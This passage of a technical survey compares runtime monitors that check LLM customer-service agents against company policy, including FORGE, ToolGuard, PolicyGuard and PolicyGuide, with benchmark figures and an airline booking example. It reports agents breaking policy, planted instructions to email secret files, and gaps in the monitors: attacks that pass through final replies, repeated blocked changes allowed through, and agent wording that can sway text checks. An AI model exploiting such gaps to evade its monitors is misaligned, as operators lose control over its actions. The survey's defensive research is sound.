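Models with open weights, which anyone can download, gained more. Their average conformance was 37.8 percent without a guard, 73.8 percent with DynaGuard and 100 percent with Agent-C. One of these models, Qwen3-32B, completed 25.5 percent of retail tasks without a guard, 9.6 percent with DynaGuard and 53.3 percent with Agent-C. A guard that helps the agent find a permitted call can evidently interfere much less with completing tasks than one that only flags violations.

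The perfect conformance follows from the design, because Agent-C checks every call against the rules before the call runs. But the trace those rules refer to contains the inputs and outputs of tool calls and the state of the tools, not the messages between the agent and the customer. Like a guard that receives only the booking call, Agent-C can't check whether the agent asked about insurance.

ContrAgent can check messages, but only against patterns. Its predicate "Said" is true if the agent's output matches a pattern, and "In" is true if the model's input does. This is adequate for the transfer sentence, whose wording is fixed. For the insurance question, a pattern can miss a paraphrase, as any keyword search can, so an agent that offers "cover in case you have to cancel" might wait indefinitely for permission to book. Xiao and colleagues chose patterns because they always give the same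 verdict on the same trace. They tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks and describe it as competitive with LLM judges, classifiers and other guardrails, with orders of magnitude less delay per call.

TemporalGuard (2026) comes closest to what the airline's policy needs. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) include it in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for checking facts. TemporalGuard turns the messages of a conversation into propositions and checks them with temporal formulas about the past, so its rules can refer to what someone wrote. Such formulas suit the summary, the insurance question and the confirmation. They can express the transfer duty only from a later point in the trace. For instance, a rule could require that if the agent's previous action was a transfer, its current action is to send the fixed sentence.

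## Joining textual checks to an action-level monitor

To enforce the airline's ban on adding checked bags that the customer did not request, a program needs the number of bags, which is in the call, and the customer's request, which only the conversation can show. A monitor can combine the two by dividing the work. A textual check answers a yes-or-no question about the messages, and the answer becomes a text predicate, a fact that a formal rule can use alongside the arguments of the call. An ordinary program then applies the rule. FORGE, whose Datalog rules appeared earlier, handles the bags like this:

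```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "book_reservation"),
           tool_arg(a, "total_baggages") > 0,
           not UserRequestedBags().
```

The monitor denies an action if it is a booking, it includes bags, and the text predicate "UserRequestedBags" is false. The first two conditions compare a name and a number, but the third is only as reliable as the textual check that evaluates it.

### Policy compiled into code

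Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. Their ToolGuards are pieces of Python code that run just before the agent calls a tool. A language model writes these guards in advance. It first matches each policy rule to the tools it governs and writes examples of compliance and violation. One example of a violation is cancelling a reservation without the customer's confirmation. The model then turns the examples into tests and rewrites each guard until it passes them or runs out of attempts.

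The best guards passed an average of 82 percent of 61 hand-written tests when they were built from a hand-made list of rules, and 75 percent when a model had also made the list. They failed more often on compliant requests than on violations, which the team attributes to invented code that kept a guard from finishing.

The team then ran the automatically written guards on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised the number of tasks the agent completed in all ten attempts from five to eleven. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised it only to six. But the test left out the benchmark's other 28 airline tasks, where a guard that wrongly blocks compliant requests would do the most damage.

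According to Zwerdling and colleagues, each ToolGuard guard receives the arguments of the call, a list of the previous messages, and access to read-only tools. They cite consent to a cancellation as an example of what a guard can look for in the messages, but they don't explain whether the generated code would recognise it by searching for "yes", by asking a language model, or in some other way. Kang and colleagues, who built the *PolicyGuard* verifier, say that ToolGuard's guards can't read the chat. They are wrong about what the guards receive, but they may well be right about what the guards can interpret.

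### From a proposed call to a verdict

FORGE keeps the rules separate from the program that applies them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) first released it as PCAS, in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, and later renamed the system and retitled the paper *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. FORGE intercepts tool calls as the agent's software sends them, so the agent itself doesn't need to change. Suppose the agent tries to book the Philadelphia flight with one checked bag, although the customer never mentioned luggage.

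1. During the conversation, FORGE has been building an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with arrows leading to the later events that may depend on it.
2. When the agent proposes the booking, FORGE holds the call and follows the arrows backwards to find everything that may have influenced it.
3. FORGE describes the situation as Datalog facts. These include the tool's name and arguments, the verified identity of whoever is acting, and the events in the graph.
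4. A Datalog engine works out what follows from the facts and the rules. Datalog is limited enough that this always finishes.
5. If "Deny" follows, FORGE blocks the call, even if another rule would allow it. If only "Allow" follows, the call goes ahead. If neither follows, FORGE uses a default.
6. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and usually a suggestion. Here the suggestion might be to set the number of bags to zero.

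The agent can ignore the suggestion, but FORGE checks every new attempt. In one test, a document contained planted instructions to send secret files to an outsider. Over five trials, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini tried nine times to email the files, and FORGE blocked every attempt.

FORGE draws an arrow whenever one event might depend on another, so some arrows are unnecessary. Palumbo and colleagues call this conservative because extra arrows may cause more blocking. That is true of a rule against acting on untrusted documents, since an extra arrow can only make an action look more suspect. But under a rule that requires confirmation, an extra arrow can allow an action that should be blocked, by linking it to a confirmation of something else.

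### Three ways to turn text into a fact

FORGE's airline rules get their text predicates from helper functions that parse the conversation, for example to find the customer's reason for cancelling. The published rules don't include the functions' code, but the failed cancellations described earlier show that the functions can miss unfamiliar wording, as keyword matching often does. The functions add little delay, since the monitor's median decision time in the customer service experiment was under a millisecond.

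A rule can also call a language model. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenClaw, a framework for personal AI agents, in which one agent may serve several people through different channels. They divide the agent of a man called Alex into four, one each for Alex himself, his manager, his project team and an outside client. His manager may learn when he is free, but not why he is busy. In outline, the rule is:

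```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "iacp_deliver_response"),
           tool_arg(a, "target_agent") = "personal",
           tool_arg(a, "requesting_agent") != "personal",
           llm_check("Does this text give reasons for
                      being unavailable?",
                     tool_arg(a, "response_text")).
```

The manager asks whether Alex is free for a meeting this week. An ordinary rule lets the manager's agent ask Alex's personal agent, which searches his private conversations and drafts a reply. The draft mentions doctor's appointments on Tuesday and Wednesday, dinner with his parents on Thursday, and stress over a failed client pitch. The personal agent can send the reply only through a tool call, so FORGE can hold it as it would hold a booking. The function "llm_check" sends the draft and the question to a language model, which finds that the draft includes reasons for Alex's unavailability,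 and FORGE denies the call.

The agent gets feedback to remove every reason and give only days and times. For the second attempt, the model receives the rejected draft and the feedback but not the private conversations, so it can't add further details from them. It writes that Alex is unavailable from Tuesday through Wednesday and on Thursday evening, and that Friday afternoon is open. This version passes the check.

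The reply no longer gives any reasons, but it may also be less accurate. It replaces two doctor's appointments with two whole days, and the model could no longer look up the times. The rule doesn't cover accuracy, so a company that cared about it would need another rule.

A keyword list would have trouble with this task because a reason for being busy can be almost anything. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that "llm_check" is probabilistic and that its error rate when someone is trying to deceive it remains an open problem. The demonstration shows one reply that the check caught and gives no error rate.

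When a check misses something, the effects are opposite in the two rules. "UserRequestedBags" appears after "not", so FORGE blocks a proper booking if the check misses that the customer requested a bag. In the other rule, "llm_check" appears without "not", so if the model misses a reason, FORGE releases private information. Before choosing a textual check, a company therefore needs to know how each rule uses the answer as well as how often the check is wrong.

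The last method checks a tool's result instead of interpreting a conversation. In another rule from the same demonstration, the project agent can't send the client anything until a vice-president has approved it. FORGE looks for a result from a designated approval tool that contains the word "approved" and that the pending call depends on. The agent can't satisfy this rule by writing a persuasive message, because only the tool can produce the event. FORGE is still searching for a string, so a result of "not approved" would also pass. The design is safe from this error because a refusal produces no approval event. The booking button described earlier could give the airline the same kind of evidence by recording a click as an event, in place of a typed yes.

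### The customer service experiment

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted every task four times with the monitor and four times without it, for 1,968 trials in each arm. The agents had the written policy in their instructions in both arms. Averaged over the three models, task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent in the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent in the retail tasks.

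The team then separated the cases in which FORGE had blocked something from the rest. A case here is one model on one task, with all four of its trials. The same cases were much less successful without the monitor:

| Cases | Number | Task success without FORGE | Task success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one denial | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no denial | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
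| Retail, at least one denial | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no denial | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Success hardly changed in cases without a denial, which is fairly good evidence that the denials caused the improvement. FORGE also made the agents more consistent. Among the 33 airline cases with a denial, the number in which the agents succeeded in all four trials rose from two without FORGE to 17 with it. The benefit depended on the model, however. FORGE blocked Gemini in only two of its 50 airline cases, so it had little opportunity to help.

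Text predicates contributed substantially to this. Of the 93 airline calls that FORGE blocked, 22 added bags the customer hadn't requested and nine got the customer's insurance preference wrong. Another 42 concerned eligibility for cancellation, which sometimes depends on the customer's stated reason. The published figures don't show how many of the 93 denials were correct. The agents still completed the task in 52 of the 68 airline trials with a denial. The other 16 could include false blocks, but an agent can also fail after a correct denial by recovering the wrong way.

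### What "zero violations" measured

The first version of the paper made a much stronger claim, that policy compliance had risen from 48 to 93 percent, with zero violations in the monitored runs. The 93 percent can't be the share of runs without a violation, because zero violations would make that share 100 percent. The results table for the experiment lists pass rates, so the 48 and 93 percent were probably rates of task success. The current version labels its figures as task success and gives no compliance rate for customer service.

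The experiment also changed. For the first version, the team chose six tasks because each tended to provoke a particular kind of violation. Two involved customers who kept pressing for a cancellation the policy didn't allow. A monitor has far more to correct in tasks like these than in the full benchmark, where many customers make ordinary requests. The first version also removed the written policy from the monitored agents' instructions. The current version leaves it in, so the two experiments compare different things.

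The result of "zero violations" was true by definition, because Palumbo and colleagues counted a violation when the agent carried out an action that broke the formal rules, and the monitor blocked any such action. The count would have been zero even if the rules had misrepresented the policy. The first version of the rules did misrepresent it in one respect, by denying every cancellation in which the customer said she had booked by accident, even if she qualified on another ground, such as a business-class ticket. A monitor that refused a customer who qualified would have broken the policy without adding to the count. The current rules include the other grounds.

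The current version also reports how often agents broke a written rule that FORGE did not enforce. Both policies limit the agent to one tool call at a time. In the airline turns where agents used tools, they made several calls 34.5 percent of the time without the monitor and 34.0 percent with it. The retail figures were 20.6 and 20.4 percent, so the monitored agents broke this rule about as often as the unmonitored ones.

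The benchmark's scores aren't an independent measure of compliance either. In 17 of the unmonitored retail trials, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks. A better measure would have people, or a judge that doesn't use the monitor's rules, compare the completed calls with the written policy. Sankar and colleagues did something similar by having a separate judge reread calls that *LEANGUARD* had allowed.

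Using the enforcement rule to count violations is less of a problem when the rule depends only on recorded events. In a drug-safety experiment, agents had to register before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. Registration produces a definite tool result, so there is little room to disagree about whether it happened.

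### How the errors add up

A rule that needs several text predicates can give the wrong result if any one of them is wrong. Suppose the airline requires a summary, an insurance question and a confirmation before a booking, and a separate check looks for each. Each check is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not the statement is present, and the errors are independent. Of 1,000 attempted bookings, 900 are valid and 100 lack exactly one of the three.

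The monitor allows a valid booking only if all three checks are right. It allows a violation only if the check for the missing item is wrong and the other two are right.

```
valid booking allowed   =  0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95  =  0.857
violation allowed       =  0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95  =  0.045
```

The monitor therefore blocks about 95 of the 100 violations, along with about 128 of the 900 valid bookings. Only 43 percent of the roughly 224 bookings it blocks are violations. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of checks and error rates.

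| Checks per booking | Error rate of each | Valid bookings blocked | Violations caught | Violations allowed | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 68% |
| 3 | 1% | 26.7 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 79% |
| 3 | 5% | 128.4 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 297.1 | 90.4 | 9.6 | 23% |

An error rate of 12.5 percent is plausible, since the most accurate model in the Dialpad tests had that rate. Even allowing for the doubtful labels in those tests, 5 percent may be optimistic for a company that hasn't tested its checks.

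Some of the assumptions make the result look worse than it would be in practice. If the errors tend to fall on the same confusing conversations, the monitor blocks fewer valid bookings, and with complete overlap it would block 45. A company can also adjust a check so that it seldom overlooks a real statement, though it will then more often accept one that isn't there. Palumbo and colleagues point out that FORGE reduces a model's uncertainty to true or false. A predicate that is barely more likely than not to be true then counts as much as one that is almost certain. They suggest probabilistic rules as a future extension.

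False blocks also do less harm if the agent can recover. If a check misses that the agent asked about insurance and blocks a valid booking, the agent can ask again. Only about 18 of the 128 customers would get a second false block if the errors were independent. But the same check will probably fail again on the same wording, so the agent has to rephrase the question, and the customer has to answer it twice.

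The feedback may lead the agent to correct something it did properly. In about nine of the 95 violations the monitor catches, it reports the missing item together with another that the agent did provide. The agent then gives both, and the repetition is mostly a nuisance.

A program can catch some of these errors by comparing the predicates. If one check finds that the customer declined insurance and another finds that the agent never offered it, one of them is probably wrong, and the program could ask a stronger model before blocking the booking. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) argue that such relations between facts stated in ordinary language need a proper theory. They say that language models have made these facts easy to evaluate but hard to trust, and they know of no general framework for reasoning with them. For now, a company has to write down the relations it can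 think of.

### What the monitor still guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE is guaranteed to block any action the rules forbid if two conditions hold. Complete mediation means that every action the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts the monitor uses correctly describe what happened.

An action-level monitor can miss a message that the agent doesn't send through a monitored tool. On AgentDojo, the collection of planted-instruction attacks, FORGE's most permissive configuration with repeated reminders of the user's request let 10 of 4,745 attacks succeed. All ten made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final reply. The agent called no tool to do this, so FORGE had no call to block.

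Text predicates weaken the condition of faithful observation. The program can copy the number of bags from the call exactly, but it has to infer from the conversation whether the customer wanted them. The guarantee for a system with text predicates is therefore conditional:

```
if action a ran, then Deny(a) did not follow from
the rules and the facts as the checks reported them
```

The airline would prefer the same statement with "the facts as they were". As with *LEANGUARD*, proving the engine correct can't close that gap.

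The weaker guarantee is still useful. If a rule requires the agent to ask about insurance and the checks find that it didn't, the monitor blocks the booking, no matter how long the customer argues or how confident the agent is. When the monitor makes a mistake, a developer can see which facts led to the decision and correct the faulty check or rule.

The agent can still affect the facts through what it writes. If it writes "You've already told me you don't want insurance", a weak check might count this as an offer and a refusal. The customer's words can also cause errors. If she writes "no bags, please" and the agent tries to book one anyway, a check that matches the word "bags" will set "UserRequestedBags" to true. FORGE then correctly applies the rule and allows the booking.

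## A verifier that reads the whole dialogue before a transaction

PolicyGuard, the verifier built by Kang and colleagues, uses a second language model to check each mutating call the agent proposes. The model reads the whole dialogue together with the airline's policy, rather than searching messages for words such as "bags", and decides whether the call may go ahead. The airline doesn't need a separate text predicate for each duty, but every decision depends on how that model interprets the conversation.

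### From the proposed booking to the verdict

In the Philadelphia conversation, the agent can look up the customer's profile and search for flights because PolicyGuard doesn't check read-only calls. When the agent calls the booking tool, PolicyGuard holds the call and sends the verifier a single prompt. The prompt contains the call and its arguments, the policy text, the checklist that a language model wrote in advance for the booking tool, and the history of messages and tool results. The verifier must mark each checklist item as met or not met before it gives a verdict. For this booking, it might mark the main items as follows.

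| Checklist item | What the dialogue contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gave her user id | She gave it, and the agent looked up her profile | Met |
| The agent searched for flights and showed the results | It searched, but described only the morning flight in full | Met, on a lenient reading |
| The agent offered insurance and the customer answered | No message mentions insurance | Not met |
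| The agent listed all the details and the customer then confirmed | The details were those of the morning flight, and she answered "yes, but" | Not met |

The verifier either passes or blocks the agent's call. If it blocks the call, it also writes one to three sentences of advice for the agent, such as "Ask whether the customer wants travel insurance at $30. Then list the later flight at $177 and get an explicit yes." PolicyGuard removes the blocked call from the conversation record and gives the agent an error message with this advice. Once the agent has followed the advice and the customer has agreed, the agent makes the same call again, and the verifier should pass it. Because the record no longer contains the blocked call, a company that wants to know how often its agent skips the insurance question has to check the verifier's own log.

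The prompt instructs the verifier to trust a value only if a tool result confirms it, so a customer can't get free bags by claiming to be a gold member. Under the prompt, the policy text has final authority, and one unmet checklist item doesn't force a block. To save space, PolicyGuard leaves out part of any message longer than 1,500 characters, so the verifier may not see all of a long booking summary.

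### What a guard loses without the dialogue

The variance formula given earlier for a guard that receives only the call has a short proof. Let Y be 1 if the call complies and 0 if it doesn't, let g be the guard's score, and let p again be the probability of compliance given the call A and the history H. For any particular history,

```
E[ (Y − g)² | H, A ]  =  p(1 − p)  +  (p − g)²
```

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading everything, perhaps because people would disagree about whether a summary was complete. The guard can affect only the second term. Without the history, its best choice is the average of p over the histories that end in this call, and the second term then averages to the variance of p over those histories.

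Suppose half of the conversations that end in the Philadelphia call comply, and the dialogue always shows which ones. Then p is 1 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The guard's best score is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.25, all because it doesn't see the dialogue. If the dialogue were less clear, with p at 0.9 in half of the conversations and 0.1 in the rest, the total error would still be 0.25, but reading the dialogue would remove only 0.16 of it, leaving 0.09.

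A real verifier also misreads some conversations. If v is its score, its error is the first term plus the average of (p − v)², so it beats the best guard that doesn't read the dialogue only if that average is smaller than the variance. In the clear case, a verifier that always answers 0 or 1 and is wrong about a quarter of the bookings also has an error of 0.25. This verifier would still make a better gate, because a guard that has to allow or block the call without reading the dialogue is wrong half the time.

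### Results on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. In 24 of them, the agent should refuse a request the policy forbids, and in the other 26 it has to complete a transaction. The verifier used the same model as the agent, so a stronger model never corrected a weaker one. The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks the agent passed in all four trials.

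| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard without checklist | PolicyGuard with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With the checklist, GPT 5.4 and Gemini each solved six more tasks and Sonnet solved three more. ToolGuard, which compiles the policy into Python code, made Sonnet and Gemini worse because it blocked too many legitimate transactions.

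Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gains came from tasks in which the agent should refuse:

| Agent | Refusal tasks (of 24), no guard | Refusal tasks, PolicyGuard | Transaction tasks (of 26), no guard | Transaction tasks, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 13 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

This matters because the agent must give the summary, ask the insurance question and get the confirmation before a transaction. Across the three agents, successful transaction tasks rose only from 24 to 26 out of 78. The agents gained seven tasks and lost five, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.56).

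The overall improvement is better supported. Across the three agents, PolicyGuard gained 20 tasks and lost five (p = 0.003). But this test counts each task once per agent, and a task that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others, so the uncertainty may be larger. The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 2 to 24 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. Sonnet had the smallest gain, so the team ran four more trials with it. Its average success rate rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

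In the retail and telecom domains, which have 114 tasks each, the team tested only GPT 5.4. Pass^4 rose from 0.596 to 0.605 in retail and from 0.193 to 0.202 in telecom, a gain of one task in each. Without the checklist, PolicyGuard lowered the scores to 0.544 and 0.149. The verifier may work in these domains, but a gain of one task is very little evidence that it does.

PolicyGuard also helped GPT 5.4 refuse more reliably when someone falsely claimed that the required approvals or checks were complete. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test on retail tasks, using a score that credits refusals only to the extent that the agent also completes matching legitimate requests. The score rose by an average of 2.03 points with PolicyGuard and 8.56 with fixed ToolGuard rules.

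### Self-checking and missing inputs

A simpler design would have the agent check its own work. Kang and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4 by returning each proposed change to the agent for a second look, with the same policy and checklist. Self-checking raised Pass^4 from 0.46 (23 tasks) to 0.50 (25 tasks), while the separate verifier raised it to 0.58 (29 tasks). The difference between the two methods was entirely in refusals.

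The agent and the verifier were the same model, so the verifier's advantage didn't come from greater ability. An agent that has spent ten messages working towards a booking may be too inclined to approve it, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. A different self-check prompt might have done better, and the gap was only four tasks, with one model tested.

The team then tested the verifier without a checklist and without the conversation, removing every message between the agent and the customer but leaving the tool calls and their results. GPT 5.4 completed none of its 104 transaction trials (26 tasks with four trials each). With the dialogue, it completed 26 percent of them. Its success rate on refusal tasks hardly changed, at 99.0 percent without the dialogue and 95.8 percent with it.

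The zero is not very surprising. If the policy requires a confirmation, a verifier without the messages can't find one and should block every transaction. The result still shows that the verifier used the messages when it had them.

But 26 percent is also a poor result. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a paper on a later system by the same researchers, gives the unguarded agent's success rate on these trials as 43.3 percent. PolicyGuard with the checklist reached 44.2 percent. The verifier without a checklist therefore blocked many transactions that would otherwise have succeeded, and adding the checklist raised the success rate to about that of the unguarded agent.

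Removing the policy text but keeping the checklist lowered the success rate from 44.2 to 28.8 percent and raised the share of blocked calls from 44 to 60 percent. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context from the policy, which helps the verifier identify checklist items that don't apply. But this version of the verifier also had to block a call whenever any item was unmet, so the stricter rule may account for part of the drop.

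### Blocks, delays and mistakes

PolicyGuard blocks a large share of the changes that agents propose, and each block lengthens the conversation.

| Agent | Proposed changes blocked | Messages per transaction task, no guard | Messages added by PolicyGuard | Average time per task, without and with PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 44.1% | 19.3 | 3.8 | 32 s, 45 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1% | 18.1 | 1.7 | 39 s, 58 s |
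| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 23.4 | 3.0 | 68 s, 112 s |

ToolGuard blocked between 71 and 79 percent of proposed changes and added 3.9 to 5.8 messages. PolicyGuard's advice probably explains part of the difference, since an agent told what is missing can ask for it instead of guessing. PolicyGuard cost only one or two cents extra per conversation. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier for GPT 5.4 cut the median delay for an approved call from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, but it also lowered pass^4 from 0.58 to 0.52.

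The block rates don't show how many blocks were wrong. Of 387 blocks, 352 came in transaction tasks, and the team's main table counts them all as false, although Kang and colleagues point out that these labels describe the task and not the particular call. The table would count the block on the Philadelphia booking as false because the customer was entitled to a flight, even though the agent had not yet asked about insurance. The violation figures have the same weakness and come from far fewer calls. In refusal tasks, PolicyGuard blocked 14 of 14 proposed changes from GPT 5.4, three of four from Sonnet, and 18 of 19 from Gemini.

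A few of the blocks the team examined closely were clearly mistakes. With Gemini, the verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because it wasn't the literal word "yes". In another task, the customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier required the agent to offer it again with the price and benefits. Gemini had completed both tasks in all four trials without a guard, but with PolicyGuard it completed the first task once and the second twice.

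The verifier also approved two calls it should have blocked. In one, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card had enough money on it. In the other, it accepted that a flight existed on the requested date. The booking system rejected both calls, so the data stayed correct and the agent received full marks.

### What the scores don't count

τ²-bench scores the final data and only certain assertions about the conversation, so higher scores don't show that agents made more of the required statements. Neither paper counts those statements in the airline tasks.

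Kang and colleagues measured one kind of skipped step, in which the agent changed data without first making a required lookup. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard reduced the share of such changes in transaction tasks from 33.8 to 29.1 percent. The later paper reports an increase for the airline, from 25.4 to 32.5 percent. It counts only conversations that ended successfully and takes its list of required lookups from ToolGuard's code, which may explain the difference. Neither paper's figures measure what the agent told the customer.

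The best evidence about procedure comes from telecom. For Kang and colleagues' later paper, two of the researchers independently listed, in order, the steps the telecom policy requires, including consent and a final check that the repair worked. They reconciled their lists, and the team applied the result to 160 trials. PolicyGuard raised the number of trials that passed the benchmark from 79 to 88, but the number that also followed every required step fell from 28 to 21.

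This doesn't mean PolicyGuard would make an airline agent skip the insurance question. In many telecom repairs, the agent tells the customer which setting to change on her own phone. The agent makes no mutating call, so the verifier doesn't run.

The airline question would be fairly easy to answer directly. In the airline trials, GPT 5.4 carried out 146 changes without PolicyGuard and 125 with it. People who didn't know which changes were made with PolicyGuard could read the conversation before each one and record whether the agent had listed the details, asked about insurance where required, and got a yes.

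### Reading the policy each time or fixing the rules in advance

Kang and colleagues argue that a verifier should have the original policy available at every decision. If a rule written in advance misstates the policy or leaves something out, as PolicyGuard's own checklist does, the verifier can still find the right requirement in the text. But the verifier has to interpret the policy again for every call, and it may misinterpret it each time.

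*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead uses a language model once, to extract rules from the policy. An ordinary program looks for defects in the rules, and a gate then checks each call against the surviving rules in microseconds, without a language model. In airline tasks with a 26-billion-parameter agent, the gate reduced the share of changes that violated the encoded rules from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. In retail, the share fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, although its task success improved.

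These figures depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. If the rule lets a single yes cover several changes, the unguarded agent's violation rate in the airline tasks is 36.8 percent instead of 66.3 percent.

A program without judgement will also enforce an absurd rule. In the first draft, a rule that the agent authenticate the customer before any action blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never begin. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the retail rules for similar defects. They found these defects before any customer used the system, but an airline might not learn that its verifier rejects "Yes, I confirm" until customers complain.

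Fixed rules work well when they depend on stored data. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compiled the airline policy into 16 rules and ran them in 100 conversations. No change that broke a rule took effect, and the rules permitted all 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. Such checks are useful because the airline's tools accept many changes that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78 percent of the airline failures it observed produced wrong data without any tool reporting an error.

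A model's reading of a policy can also be much worse than PolicyGuard's results suggest. *PROBE* (2026) trains agents to search for policy violations by other agents. Two people labelled 208 judgements on four policies and agreed almost perfectly, but the LLM judge agreed with them on only 39.6 percent. When one training method rewarded violations that the judge reported, reports under one of the policies rose from 133 to 302, and an exact check confirmed none of them. These policies may have been unusually hard to judge, but a company should still compare its verifier with human labels before relying on it.

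A fixed rule could have caught one of PolicyGuard's wrong approvals by comparing the gift card's balance with the fare, but it could not have decided whether "yes, but put me on the later flight" confirms a booking. Yu and colleagues also place policies about what an agent may say outside the scope of their system. An airline could therefore use fixed rules for the 24 requirements that don't need the dialogue and send only the other 19 to a verifier. This would give the verifier less to check, but might not reduce the delay it adds. Yu and colleagues' reimplementation of PolicyGuard's verifier made conversations take 74 percent longer on average.

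### Guiding the agent through the whole conversation

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent proposes a change, which may be long after the agent made its mistake. Kang and colleagues designed PolicyGuide to give advice earlier. A language model first turns the policy into a workflow graph, a map of the steps of a compliant conversation. The airline's graph has 158 nodes, each with a condition that the conversation must satisfy before the agent moves on.

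Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier reads the conversation and finds the customer's place in the graph. It checks one node after another, stops at the first one whose condition isn't met, and tells the agent what to do about it. An ordinary program stores the position, separately for each request if the customer has several. The instructions distinguish two kinds of evidence more clearly than PolicyGuard's do. Facts about the booking have to come from tool results, but the customer's choices and consent can come from her messages.

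In the Philadelphia conversation, PolicyGuide would run as soon as the customer wrote "yes, but put me on the later flight". It would find that the agent hadn't asked about insurance or listed the later flight, and would tell the agent to do both. An agent that followed this advice wouldn't make the faulty call. If the agent called the booking tool anyway, PolicyGuide would intercept the call and run the verifier again.

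Kang and colleagues prove that a verifier can keep the whole procedure valid only if it runs before every action that could be the first wrong step. The proof assumes that the verifier never errs and that the agent can't override it. Checking only mutating calls satisfies the condition if every first mistake is a mutating call. This is often false in telecom, where 27 of the 50 requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with two of 43 for the airline and one of 28 for retail. PolicyGuide doesn't fully satisfy the condition either, because the agent can take several steps between customer messages.

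The results follow this pattern. All three columns show pass^4 with GPT 5.4.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

In telecom, PolicyGuide scored 41 points higher than PolicyGuard, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 53. In the other two domains, the intervals include zero. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide completed nine of the 26 transaction tasks and 22 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four trials, while PolicyGuard completed five transaction tasks and all 24 refusal tasks. With Sonnet, the two systems tied at 0.78.

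The agent also followed the telecom procedure far more often with PolicyGuide than with PolicyGuard. With PolicyGuide, 90 of the 160 audited trials were successful and included every required step in order, compared with 21 with PolicyGuard. But PolicyGuide had 142 successful trials in total, so in 52 of them the agent succeeded without fully following the procedure.

To test whether the agent could follow the graph by itself, the team removed the verifier and put the graph in the agent's instructions. This version's Pass^4 on 40 retail tasks was 0.350, compared with 0.575 with no guard and 0.725 with full PolicyGuide. In the telecom audit, it succeeded on only 78 trials, but it followed the procedure in 63 of them. That is 81 percent, compared with 63 percent for full PolicyGuide, though the two versions succeeded on different sets of trials.

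PolicyGuide is much more expensive than PolicyGuard. It calls the verifier seven to twelve times per conversation, at a cost of 34 to 56 cents, and conversations take more than five times as long as with no guard. For an airline whose policy consists mostly of conditions to satisfy before a booking, the small and uncertain gain may not justify the added cost and delay.

PolicyGuide's gate is also easier to get past. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message but lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. Kang and colleagues tested this at 13 points in recorded conversations by forcing the agent to repeat the blocked change ten times, and PolicyGuide allowed all 130 attempts.

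## Checking a reply before it is sent

A gate on transactions cannot stop most of what an agent writes. The agent can promise a refund without calling a tool, misstate the rules, or report a cancellation that never happened. It can also recommend a hotel that an attacker chose, as in the FORGE tests. To prevent such harm, a company has to check the message before sending it.

### A false statement that cost an airline money

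In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and the airline refused the partial refund.

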